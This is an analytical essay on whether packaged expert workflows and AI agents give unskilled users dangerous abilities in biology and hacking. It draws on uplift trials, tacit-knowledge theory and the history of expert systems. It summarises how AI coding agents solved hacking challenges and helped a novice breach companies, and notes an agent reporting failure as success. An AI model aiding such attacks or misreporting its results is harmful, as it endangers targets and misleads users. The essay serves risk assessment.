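# Do packaged expert workflows give unskilled users dangerous capabilities?

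## What is being packaged, and for whom

A packaged expert workflow is a skilled person's way of doing a job, put into a form that other people can use. The package may be a set of written instructions, a script, a collection of prompts, or an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools and continues based on the results. Firms build these packages so that ordinary staff can do work that once needed a specialist. In biology and computer hacking, letting unskilled people do specialist work is a security concern, because a shortage of skill may be part of the reason serious attacks are rare.

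Findings published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether that scarcity still protects anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed a laboratory workflow. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a trial by the research organisation RAND, found generally insignificant gains at complete hacking tasks. But *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, June 2026) described a man with little skill who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of AI agents.

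RAND's own researchers supplied much of the explanation. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the hacking trial, the harder of which nearly all the participants had failed, to Claude Code, an agent that the AI company Anthropic sells mainly for programming. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The models were newer than those in the trial, and the system now carried out the steps itself instead of advising a person. The retest does not show how much each change contributed.

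### Codification, harnesses and novices

Codification means turning what a skilled person does into instructions, rules or programs that others can use. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides it into model building, language creation and the writing of messages. For bread, this means identifying the stages of mixing, rising and baking, choosing words such as "knead" and units such as grams, and then writing the recipe. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* reviews the economists' view that codification converts knowledge into information, and objects that a reader needs knowledge to decode the message. Even if the writer adds a glossary, the reader needs knowledge to understand it.

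A harness is the code, prompts, tool connections and checks that developers build around an AI model so that it can carry out a workflow. The model produces text, and the harness gives it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the term in much the same way, treats "scaffold" as a synonym, and notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and model together. Usage varies, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "harness" only for the layer that connects the model to its tools. It uses "Skill" for a folder of written procedures, sometimes with scripts and worked examples, that this layer loads when a task needs it. Under the broader definition, the Skill is part of the harness,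 and it is the part most likely to contain an expert's know-how.

A novice is a person without training or experience in the task, but studies draw the line in different places. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues had minimal laboratory experience, although half came from biological fields. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology tasks, relied on self-reported backgrounds. It used ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy for written questions, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience for the coding tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" as a novice. A person can therefore be a novice in biology and a competent programmer, and a finding about one study's novices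 may not hold for another's.

### Uplift compared with what?

Uplift is the improvement in what a person achieves with a tool, compared with a stated alternative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, define studies of it in similar terms: they measure how far AI shifts human performance relative to a counterfactual. In its simplest form,

uplift = (success rate with the tool) − (success rate with the alternative).

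Some studies report the ratio of the two rates instead.

An agent's measured uplift depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose that, out of 100 novices, 1 completes a task unaided, 20 complete it with the internet, 25 with the internet and a chatbot, and 60 with an agent. The agent's uplift is 59 percentage points (sixtyfold) over no help, 40 points (threefold) over the internet, and 35 points (2.4-fold) over the internet and a chatbot. If an equally good agent is already free to download, a newly released one has zero uplift over it, though 60 in 100 novices still succeed with the new one.

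None of these figures is the right one for every purpose. The comparison with the internet, which Hong and colleagues used, measures the value of AI to someone who can already search and watch videos. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about what it adds to the models already in circulation. But if each release improves a little on the last, every comparison looks harmless while the total gain becomes large. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. OpenAI avoids it in its biological and chemical threshold by fixing the baseline at unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The measured uplift then includes whatever other AI systems have made possible since, so it exceeds the difference that withholding one new model would make.

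Even "no AI" is less definite than it sounds, because AI assistants add to software that people already use. One of the same interviewees pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

### Three ways for skill to reach a user

An expert's skill can reach someone else as instructions that the user must carry out, a program that runs fixed steps, or an agent that chooses its own steps.

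A person with a recipe does everything by hand, and the recipe leaves out a lot. It may give a kneading time, but the cook has to feel when the dough is ready, guess how far the oven's temperature is from the number on its dial, and work out what went wrong if the loaf comes out flat.

A bread machine takes over the kneading, the timing and the heat. Its owner still has to buy suitable flour, measure it, notice that the yeast is too old and pick the right setting. The machine runs the same programme whether or not the owner has done these things properly. In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) used this appliance to test a well-known claim in management theory, that its designers had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge, the know-how a skilled person uses but has not put into words. They analysed how people make bread with and without the machine, and concluded that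 it mimics the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions and that the rest of its success depends on what other people contribute. For security, this means that a working package does not prove that anyone has codified the expert's skill, and that a novice may get the result without such codification if the surroundings supply what the package lacks.

An agent is like a robot cook that takes the order "a loaf for someone who cannot eat wheat". It picks a recipe, corrects the dough if it is too wet, and starts again if the first loaf collapses. The user still has to know what to ask for, provide a kitchen and ingredients, and judge the result. Bread is easy to judge, but when the product is harder to judge, an unskilled user may accept a failure that the agent has reported as a success.

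Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* makes the same division in software, separating workflows, in which "predefined code paths" direct the AI model, from agents, which decide how to proceed as results come in. In hacking, Sperisen and colleagues contrast the "script kiddie", an attacker who depends on code that more skilled programmers have prepared, with the user of an agent that writes and runs such code on demand. If the target does not match the prepared code, the script kiddie is stuck, while an agent can try something else.

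The division also resolves some of the conflict between the trials and the break-ins. Hacking takes place on computers, so an agent can perform nearly every step. In an ordinary laboratory, the user does the physical work, and even a very capable model mostly provides better instructions and answers questions. OpenAI sets a separate, higher threshold for the exception, a model that completes the whole cycle through connected equipment without human intervention.

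### The harness's skill and the model's skill

Suppose the robot cook bakes an excellent loaf. The loaf alone doesn't show whether a master baker wrote the instructions or the AI model inside the robot could already bake. Many reports of what "an AI agent" has achieved don't distinguish between these explanations. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calls this the attribution problem and says that a joint result cannot be credited to one component without a comparison designed for the purpose. *When Agents Fail* (2026) adds that a harness with extensive support for a particular task may be doing part of the task itself.

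The most direct way to measure how much written expertise adds to a model's ability is to run the same tasks with and without it. Li and colleagues did this on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and harness, using packages of procedures that people had written. They rejected packages that gave away the solution to a particular task. With the packages, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain in cybersecurity was 18.9 points, though on only seven tasks.

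But a package need not come from a human expert. *Skill∞* (2026), an automatic method that refines packages over repeated rounds, reached 60.7% on SkillsBench tasks, against 56.4% with human-curated packages and 45.5% without any. Earlier, when Li and colleagues had three of the agents write their own packages first, the agents scored 8 to 12 points lower than with none. The supply of experts willing to write down what they know may be a weaker limit than that early result suggested.

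Packages also add less where the model can already do the work. In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), an agent with no package passed 77.8% of its attempts at 15 hacking challenges, and written procedures made little difference. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that in one category of tasks, written skills raised a small model's score by 14.2 points and a leading model's by 3.1. SkillsBench shows clear exceptions to this tendency. The weakest combination gained the least, possibly because following instructions also takes some ability, and the one that scored highest unaided still gained 15.8 points.

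Other researchers keep the tasks the same and swap the harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. On medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributed 58% of the variation in results to the model, 12% to the harness, and another 12% to how particular models and harnesses combined. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that in software engineering, the advantage of a complex harness over a minimal one generally shrinks as models improve.

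These results support the view that the model matters more, with two reservations. First, how much the model matters depends on which models are tested, and ShellBench included some weak ones. Its three best models differ by 1.1 points on average, whereas one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 53.2% in one harness and 64.7% in another. *AgenticVBench* (2026) found a wider gap on a video-production task, where GPT-5.5 scored 38% in one harness and 18% in another. A user who already has a leading model may therefore gain more from a better harness than from a different leading model. Second, and more important here, the harnesses in ShellBench are general-purpose products, none of which packages a specialist's method for the task, so swapping them reveals little about what such a method would add. SkillsBench comes closer to testing that.

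In both of the 2026 hacking cases, the knowledge of hacking came largely from the model. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, are general tools for programmers. Sperisen and colleagues added no hacking expertise to theirs, and the man who broke into the 14 companies often gave only vague instructions, according to Help Net Security. The harness was essential because it let the model act, but neither case is good evidence about packaged expertise in the narrow sense of an expert's own method in a novice's hands. They are evidence about the abilities inside a model, a broader problem and perhaps one that is harder to contain, because those abilities are available to everyone who can use the model unless the developer restricts them, while an expert's package helps only those who obtain it.

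### What each kind of evidence can show

Expert systems were rule-based programs that firms built to reproduce specialists' judgement. Histories of these systems and of weapons programmes trace how skill passed over years among people with real motives and budgets, which no trial can match. But those people worked from documents, colleagues and fixed programs, so the histories apply to AI agents only by analogy.

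Randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to have a tool or not, are the best way to tell whether the tool caused a difference. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies, and their doubts were mostly about others generalising from the results. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. They test one route to a harmful result, and finding no uplift there does not rule it out on other routes. Skill at using AI also matters. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used it, but thought the same person might succeed six months later. By then the models have usually changed too, and a trial with human participants is expensive to repeat.

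Testing an agent by itself is quick and cheap, which let RAND revisit its challenges so soon. Such a test measures what the system can do with almost no help, and leaves out the mistakes a real user might make. RAND's challenges also had no defenders who might notice an attack and respond.

Recovered logs and AI companies' reports cover real users and real targets, which experiments lack. But they have no control group, so they cannot establish what an attacker would have achieved with older tools. They are also not a fair sample, because investigators see only the attackers who were caught, and careless people are probably over-represented among them.

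Threat models, explicit accounts of who might cause a harm and by what stages, combine all of this into an estimate. The estimate depends heavily on the bottleneck, the stage whose difficulty limits success at the whole task. If a novice has a 90% chance at each of three independent stages and a 1% chance at a fourth, also independent, the chance of completing all four is about 0.7%. Perfect help with the three easy stages raises that only to 1%, while help that instead raises the chance at the hard stage to 50% raises it to about 36%.

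## Tacit knowledge: what can be written down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, is the best-known source for the idea that instructions cannot make a person skilled. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million, for example, but usually cannot say how. Physical skills are similar. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) points out that a cyclist may keep his balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he does it.

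The critical essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* notes that "cannot tell" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody could ever put the knowledge into words, in which case no written package will contain it. But if it means only that a particular person cannot do so now, a package may contain the knowledge once someone works out what to write.

Polanyi's own treatment of cycling shows how much depends on who has to use the words. To recover from a lean, a rider must steer along a curve whose radius r depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

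r ∝ v²/α

To stay balanced, a cyclist must steer a curve whose radius quadruples when the speed doubles and halves when the lean doubles. This rule is explicit, but a learner can't use it because nobody can do the calculation in time. The sociologist Harry Collins has remarked that a robot with faster reactions might be able to ride by it. So a machine may be able to follow a written rule that people can't.

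Polanyi thought written rules were of limited use, even to people with time to read them. He calls the rules of an art "maxims" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958; passages reproduced in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020), and says they help only someone who can integrate them into a practical knowledge of the art. For example, "knead until smooth" helps a person who has felt smooth dough. Learners get the rest by apprenticeship. According to the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, an apprentice who watches and copies a master unconsciously picks up even rules that the master does not explicitly know.

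### Collins's three kinds

Collins has studied how scientists pass on skills since the early 1970s, and he thinks Polanyi treated several different things as one mystery. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Most skilled work involves all three.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that this is commonly because the expert is keeping a secret or does not realise that the other person needs to know. A text can include this knowledge once someone notices that it is missing. A program can too, and its user may never need to know that it was missing. An agent can use whatever part of this knowledge is in the model's training text or the harness, and it can work out some of the rest by trial and error if it can see its failures.

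Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Text conveys it poorly because the reader still has to practise. A machine can often do the same task without it. Collins gives the example of typing. Skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned, but an automatic typing machine does not, so the limit comes from human bodies rather than the task. The problem hardly arises for an agent that works entirely on a computer. In a laboratory, either robotic equipment performs the movement or the novice has to learn it through practice.

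Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working there. It includes the rules of a language and how to ride a bicycle in traffic, as distinct from how to balance on one. Collins also includes a master baker's judgement of how much a finished loaf may vary, which he thinks a machine cannot take over. Scientists use the same kind of knowledge to decide what to ignore. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a survey in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard detection method. One physicist called the paper professionally done, but the physicists still recognised it as fringe work and put it aside, partly because they had never heard of the journal or the author. A novice who collects instructions from the internet has no comparable sense of which ones to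 trust.

Collins holds that nobody can at present foresee how to make collective knowledge explicit, which would keep it out of texts and fixed programs. His position on AI models is less settled. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) says that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than older programs did, because they learn from human language instead of a programmer's rules. But a model trained on the whole internet learns from reliable and unreliable groups alike, without the upbringing that teaches a person to tell them apart. Collins and Thorne add that experts at the edge of a field settle much of what they know in conversations that models have had no access to, though they accept that models able to handle speech could in principle learn from them. If they are right, an agent can carry whatever collective knowledge has left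 traces in writing, which may be a great deal for a mature technique.

Other philosophers dispute parts of this scheme. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* denies that communities hold tacit knowledge, and explains the same abilities through individuals' social capacity to understand and interpret one another. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Budding that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, Davies requires that a system use the same internal state in every case to which a given piece of knowledge applies. Davies himself denied that neural networks meet this requirement.

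*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* raises a different objection, that Collins has described tasks rather than knowledge. A typist's know-how does not become less tacit because a machine can type. That seems right as philosophy, but for security, as with the bread machine, what matters is whether the task gets done.

### Copying the TEA laser

Collins developed these ideas by studying trained physicists, not novices. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

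In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search of citations added none. He interviewed members of the seven laboratories in depth, and later members of five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not.

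Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on or exchanged staff. The person they learned from also needed first-hand experience. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

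Only part of this was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Competing scientists withheld information, and one told Collins that he always told the truth, but "not the whole truth". Others did not know which details mattered. Collins and Thorne give the best-known case. Builders who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy component on the bench, which made one connecting wire long, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its layout, which had a short wire. Their lasers could work even if nobody understood that a long wire had too much inductance, which resists rapid changes in current. Physicists later understood the role of inductance and wrote it down.

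*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this was knowledge, since nobody seems to have known that the wire mattered. Either way, a packaged copy of a working system can include a feature that nobody could have put into the instructions.

Written information could also overstate the precision required. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the machining impossible. But another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

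A few cases like this can refute the claim that a published description is always enough for a competent physicist, but they can't show that written sources are never enough. Collins acknowledged this, and added that a laboratory might even reinvent the laser without reading anything. A few failures also can't establish a success rate. If five laboratories had tried from documents alone, each with a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in twenty. Collins called his case untypical, because he had chosen a new, experimental field in which unwritten knowledge would be easy to see. The documents were also getting better. One recent article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, though its first step had been to telephone the article's writers.

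Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a longer delay. Western scientists did not manage to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire until 1999, about 20 years after the original, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. Both cases are good evidence that skill can spread slowly and depend on personal contact, as scholars of weapons programmes have also argued. But they are poor evidence for a permanent barrier, because others eventually acquired the skill.

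### The Dreyfus model of skill

*Mind over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describes five stages in how a person's skill changes with experience. A novice follows rules that take no experience to apply, as when a learner driver changes gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver notices too many cues to attend to them all, so he chooses a goal and concentrates on what bears on it. A proficient driver sees at once that he is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert slows down without having to decide.

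According to the brothers, experts rely on their familiarity with thousands of particular situations rather than applying the beginner's rules faster. An expert asked to state rules will therefore give the ones he remembers from his training but no longer uses, which would help explain why the builders of expert systems found it hard to extract rules from specialists.

Hubert Dreyfus's own record on chess is the standard argument against drawing conclusions about machines from this description of human learning. He argued that grandmasters take in the board as a whole, while a computer can only search through possible moves, which soon become too numerous for any machine. As Collins recounts, Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Computers did so by searching only a little further ahead and estimating how strong each position was. This undermines the inference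 from how people do a task to what the task requires, though it doesn't contradict the description of human learning. Psychologists of expertise have also criticised the description itself, questioning whether people really pass through distinct stages and whether experts reason as little as the model implies.

### A direct test with maths tutors

If experts know more than they can tell, guidance drawn from their actions should work better than guidance drawn from their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths tutoring. It used records of real tutoring conversations with primary-school children, each ending in a child's mistake. Each mistake had two replies, one from the original novice tutor and one from an expert.

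The guidance that experts had articulated came from an earlier study, which used interviews with four expert tutors to produce a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. For the rival guidance, Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. They added two more versions to separate the possible causes of any advantage. GPT-4o wrote one without seeing any conversations. For the other, it saw the conversations but had to produce exactly three steps, like the experts' framework.

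Cho and colleagues randomly assigned adults in the United States with no experience of tutoring maths to one of the four kinds of guidance or to none. Everyone saw the same three example conversations with expert replies, then wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's for the same mistake, averaged over the two criteria, so a smaller gap means the novice did better.

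| Guidance given to novices | Final sample | Gap to experts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| Articulated by experts | 87 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 85 | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Inferred from conversations, three steps required | 94 | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Inferred from conversations, free format | 91 | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

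The free-format guidance inferred from conversations narrowed the gap by 0.93 points compared with no guidance and by 0.52 points compared with the experts' own account, and both differences were statistically significant. It also outperformed the other two AI-written versions, by 0.57 and 0.55 points. Novices who received it scored about as well as the experts, but the interval is too wide to establish that they were equal.

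The comparison with no guidance may slightly overstate how much the guidance helped. Cho and colleagues recruited 100 people per group and excluded those who ignored instructions or failed an attention check. The check asked about the steps in the guidance, which the unguided group had never seen, and that group lost only one person. The comparison between the inferred and the articulated guidance does not have this problem.

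Nearly all of the inferred guidance's advantage over the experts' account was in caring, where the difference was 0.82 points, and usefulness did not differ significantly. The first step in the inferred guidance was to acknowledge the child's effort, and around 60% of replies from novices who were given it opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement was only one option in a long list.

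Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi. It does show that the experts' account left out something a model could recover from their behaviour. But any tutor could have said "praise the effort first", so the missing piece looks like what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which could be put into words but hasn't been. A longer interview, or a framework designed for beginners, might have supplied it.

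A companion experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote the replies, gives another reason for caution. The inferred guidance raised GPT-4o's score by 0.72 points over no guidance and by 0.25 over the experts' framework, but two sets of general teaching tips from American colleges did about as well overall. Replies written with the inferred guidance scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness than those written with the tips, but no higher on caring. Cho and colleagues did not test the tips with human novices, so such free advice might have closed much of the same gap.

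The scoring is fairly reliable. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies without knowing where they came from. Their rankings correlated well with GPT-4o's on caring (0.79) and less well on usefulness (0.54), and a scoring model from a different company produced a similar pattern. But no child read the novices' replies, so the experiment measured how good the tutoring looked and not whether anyone learned from it.

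### From written replies to manual work

Tutoring by text suits this method unusually well because the expert's whole performance is in the transcript, so the model gets everything the pupil saw. A written record of bench work, however, leaves out how hard the worker pressed and what made her stop and look again. Video and sensors would capture some of that, but not what she felt.

The novices could also act on the guidance at once because they already knew how to write a kind sentence and only needed a reminder. To follow an instruction about touch or timing, readers need an ability they may not have, and better wording can't replace the practice needed to develop it.

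Mistakes also do more damage in manual work. A tutor's reply can be slightly worse than an expert's and still be useful, while a long physical procedure may yield nothing if one step goes wrong, and the cause may be hard to find. One of Collins's physicists said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. With equipment that unreliable, a beginner cannot easily tell an error from bad luck. Hacking is closer to tutoring in the first two respects, since most of it is text.

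### What the theories predict

On Polanyi's view, a written package should help people who have some practical skill much more than it helps novices. The Dreyfus brothers would expect it to work for a novice in routine cases but fail in unusual ones, which the novice might not recognise as unusual. Both accounts concern a person who has to become skilled, so they imply little about an agent that does the work itself, as Claude Code did when it solved RAND's hacking challenges.

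Collins's theory also applies to machines, and its predictions depend on the kind of knowledge and the age of the technique. Unstated details make a new technique hard to copy, but less so as people write them down. Bodily skill stops mattering wherever equipment takes over the movement. The need for judgement learned in a community should remain a barrier longest, especially where experts still disagree. Collins and Thorne, who are generally sceptical about AI, say that molecular biologists agree so closely on procedure that much of their work consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute to such work, although they maintain that it too rests on tacit knowledge.

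If Cho and colleagues are right that the main obstacle is experts' difficulty in explaining what they do, packages should improve wherever good records of expert behaviour exist, even if no expert writes anything down. The model that produces the guidance also has to be capable enough. Guidance from Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from early 2024, did not help.

These views differ most on a novice who does well-established laboratory work by hand and can ask a capable AI model questions. Polanyi would expect most such novices to stall because they lack the practical knowledge needed to make sense of the model's advice. Under Collins's scheme, they could get much further, because most of the unstated details of an old technique have since been published, and what remains to be learned is largely manual skill.

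## Expert systems and deskilling in ordinary work

Some of the expert systems that universities and companies built in the 1970s and 1980s performed as well as the specialists they imitated. But nearly everyone who used them already knew the job, so we can't infer from their success alone what a novice could have done with one.

### How a rule-based system worked

A typical expert system had a store of if-then rules and a separate program, the interpreter, that worked out which rules applied to the case at hand. An invented system for diagnosing failed bread might contain this rule:

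> IF the loaf is dense
> AND the dough did not double in size before baking
> AND the water was hotter than 55 °C
> THEN the heat killed the yeast (certainty 0.8).

Suppose a user reports a dense loaf. The interpreter looks for rules that conclude with a cause of dense loaves, finds this one and checks its conditions in turn. The first already holds. The program asks whether the dough doubled in size, and the user answers no. It asks how hot the water was, and the user answers 60 °C. All the conditions hold, so the program records that heat killed the yeast. A second rule links dead yeast to a remedy, so the program advises using lukewarm water next time.

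MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed to advise doctors on treating serious infections, reasoned backwards from a question in this way. It also allowed for doubt. It took the certainty of the least certain condition and multiplied it by the certainty of the rule, so a baker who is only 0.9 sure that the dough failed to double gets a conclusion with certainty 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If another rule supports the same conclusion with certainty 0.5, it closes half of the remaining distance to 1:

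0.72 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.86

The experts supplied the certainties for the rules from their own judgement.

Now suppose the baker forgot the yeast. The dough did not rise and the water was hot, but no rule checks whether there was any yeast to kill, so the program gives the same advice with the same certainty.

### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each chose a treatment from the same written summaries. The people were five infectious disease specialists, a research fellow in the field, a junior doctor and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that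 one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most raters accepted the choice (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average (range) | 55.5% (42.5–62.5%) | 4.4 (3–5) | 0.4 (0–1) |
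| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Ten cases are too few to show that it was better than the specialists, though they are decent evidence that it performed at their level.

The last row is the most relevant to novices. The student had just spent six weeks on an infectious-disease ward, could consult any textbook and had no time limit, but the raters accepted only 30% of the student's choices. A student who copied MYCIN's answers would have scored 65%, which is 35 percentage points more than this student scored with access to textbooks. Nobody ran that experiment, and one student is a small sample, but the gap suggests that MYCIN's rules contained something a beginner could not quickly learn from reading.

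The imaginary student would also have had a lot of help, because somebody had examined the patients, ordered the laboratory tests and recorded the findings before MYCIN's work began. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the program's opening instructions, which are written for a user whose patient may have an infection. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) likewise described a system into which physicians entered the data. MYCIN packaged only one decision in a doctor's job, the choice of drugs. It never went into routine clinical use.

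The rules were also unsuitable for training students, and people who had not written them found them hard to modify. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), a review of several such projects, gives one likely reason. MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to treatments, but the program had no model of how a disease causes its symptoms or why a treatment works. A user could get a good answer from it without learning much medicine.

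### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used an expert system daily for years. Digital let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers individually, so most orders were unique, and some lacked essential parts or combined parts that did not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program called R1 to do both tasks, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

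McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* (1981) that a first version of the program, with about 250 rules, took three person-months and could handle simple orders. In autumn 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders, spending one to eight hours on each. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than the human editors worked out. McDermott and Digital's engineers corrected the program after every ten orders, so the review was partly a test and partly further training.

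R1 had more trouble in daily use. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott says the reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about parts, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in typed input, and confusion by the person filing the report. Only the first three were the program's fault, so if no order had more than one report, the program failed on roughly 24% of orders. People at Digital had expected it to get at least 90% right by then. McDermott attributed the failures to R1 having so far processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

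XCON improved, and by 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, it was configuring more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than the old process.

The people who worked with R1 (also called XCON) were skilled. The first person to run it in a factory was the technical editor who had done the same job by hand, and who now checked each diagram before it went to the technicians. Bobrow and colleagues report that the editors later produced more and were happier, because the program handled the repetitive orders and left them the interesting ones. The technicians had always worked from other people's diagrams, so R1 did not have them doing work that once needed an editor's skill.

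Maintaining the program created a new kind of skilled job. Digital set up a group of 12 people to collect data on parts, revise the rules and fit the program into the company's routines. Those who revised the rules needed about three months to become proficient in the programming language. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, says in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the company needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the system alone. Digital then started a training programme for future maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

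Bobrow and colleagues put the total effort on XCON at more than 50 person-years, some 200 times what the first version took. Part of this went into new functions and new computer models, but the work did not decrease as the system matured. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had reached 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year (around 60 a week), and that changing them was becoming more difficult.

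This burden arose largely because Digital kept releasing new products. A package for a task that stays the same needs much less attention. For example, a 20-year-old bread machine can still work with little upkeep.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of the early work on expert systems, argued in the late 1970s that the hard part of building them was turning experts' knowledge into rules. The interpreter, the program that applied the rules, was fairly simple and could be reused for many subjects, but someone had to extract the rules for each subject by hand. Feigenbaum called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and the name became standard.

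McDermott's account shows why extracting expert knowledge was slow. He learned the basics of configuration from an engineer and two manuals, then showed the program's output to experts and asked what was wrong with it. An expert who spotted a mistake could usually say what the program should have done, and the mistake often brought related situations to mind, so one conversation might yield several rules. In five months the program grew from 250 rules to 750, so the special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. For two parts of the job, the experts wrongly insisted that they had already told McDermott everything relevant.

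This was mostly what Collins would call relational tacit knowledge, which the experts could state once an error reminded them to. So the bottleneck made codification slow and expensive, but not impossible. The method also depended on an expert who could spot the flaws in a diagram. Without one, somebody trying to package a skill has no reliable source of corrections.

One gap in R1's knowledge concerned factory practice rather than the editors' technical knowledge. When an order lacked essential parts, R1 added them, which McDermott regarded as one of the main reasons for building the program. The factory instead assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and R1's diagrams for those orders were useless on the factory floor until McDermott changed the program. He learned of the factory's practice when a manager complained, six months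 after regular use began.

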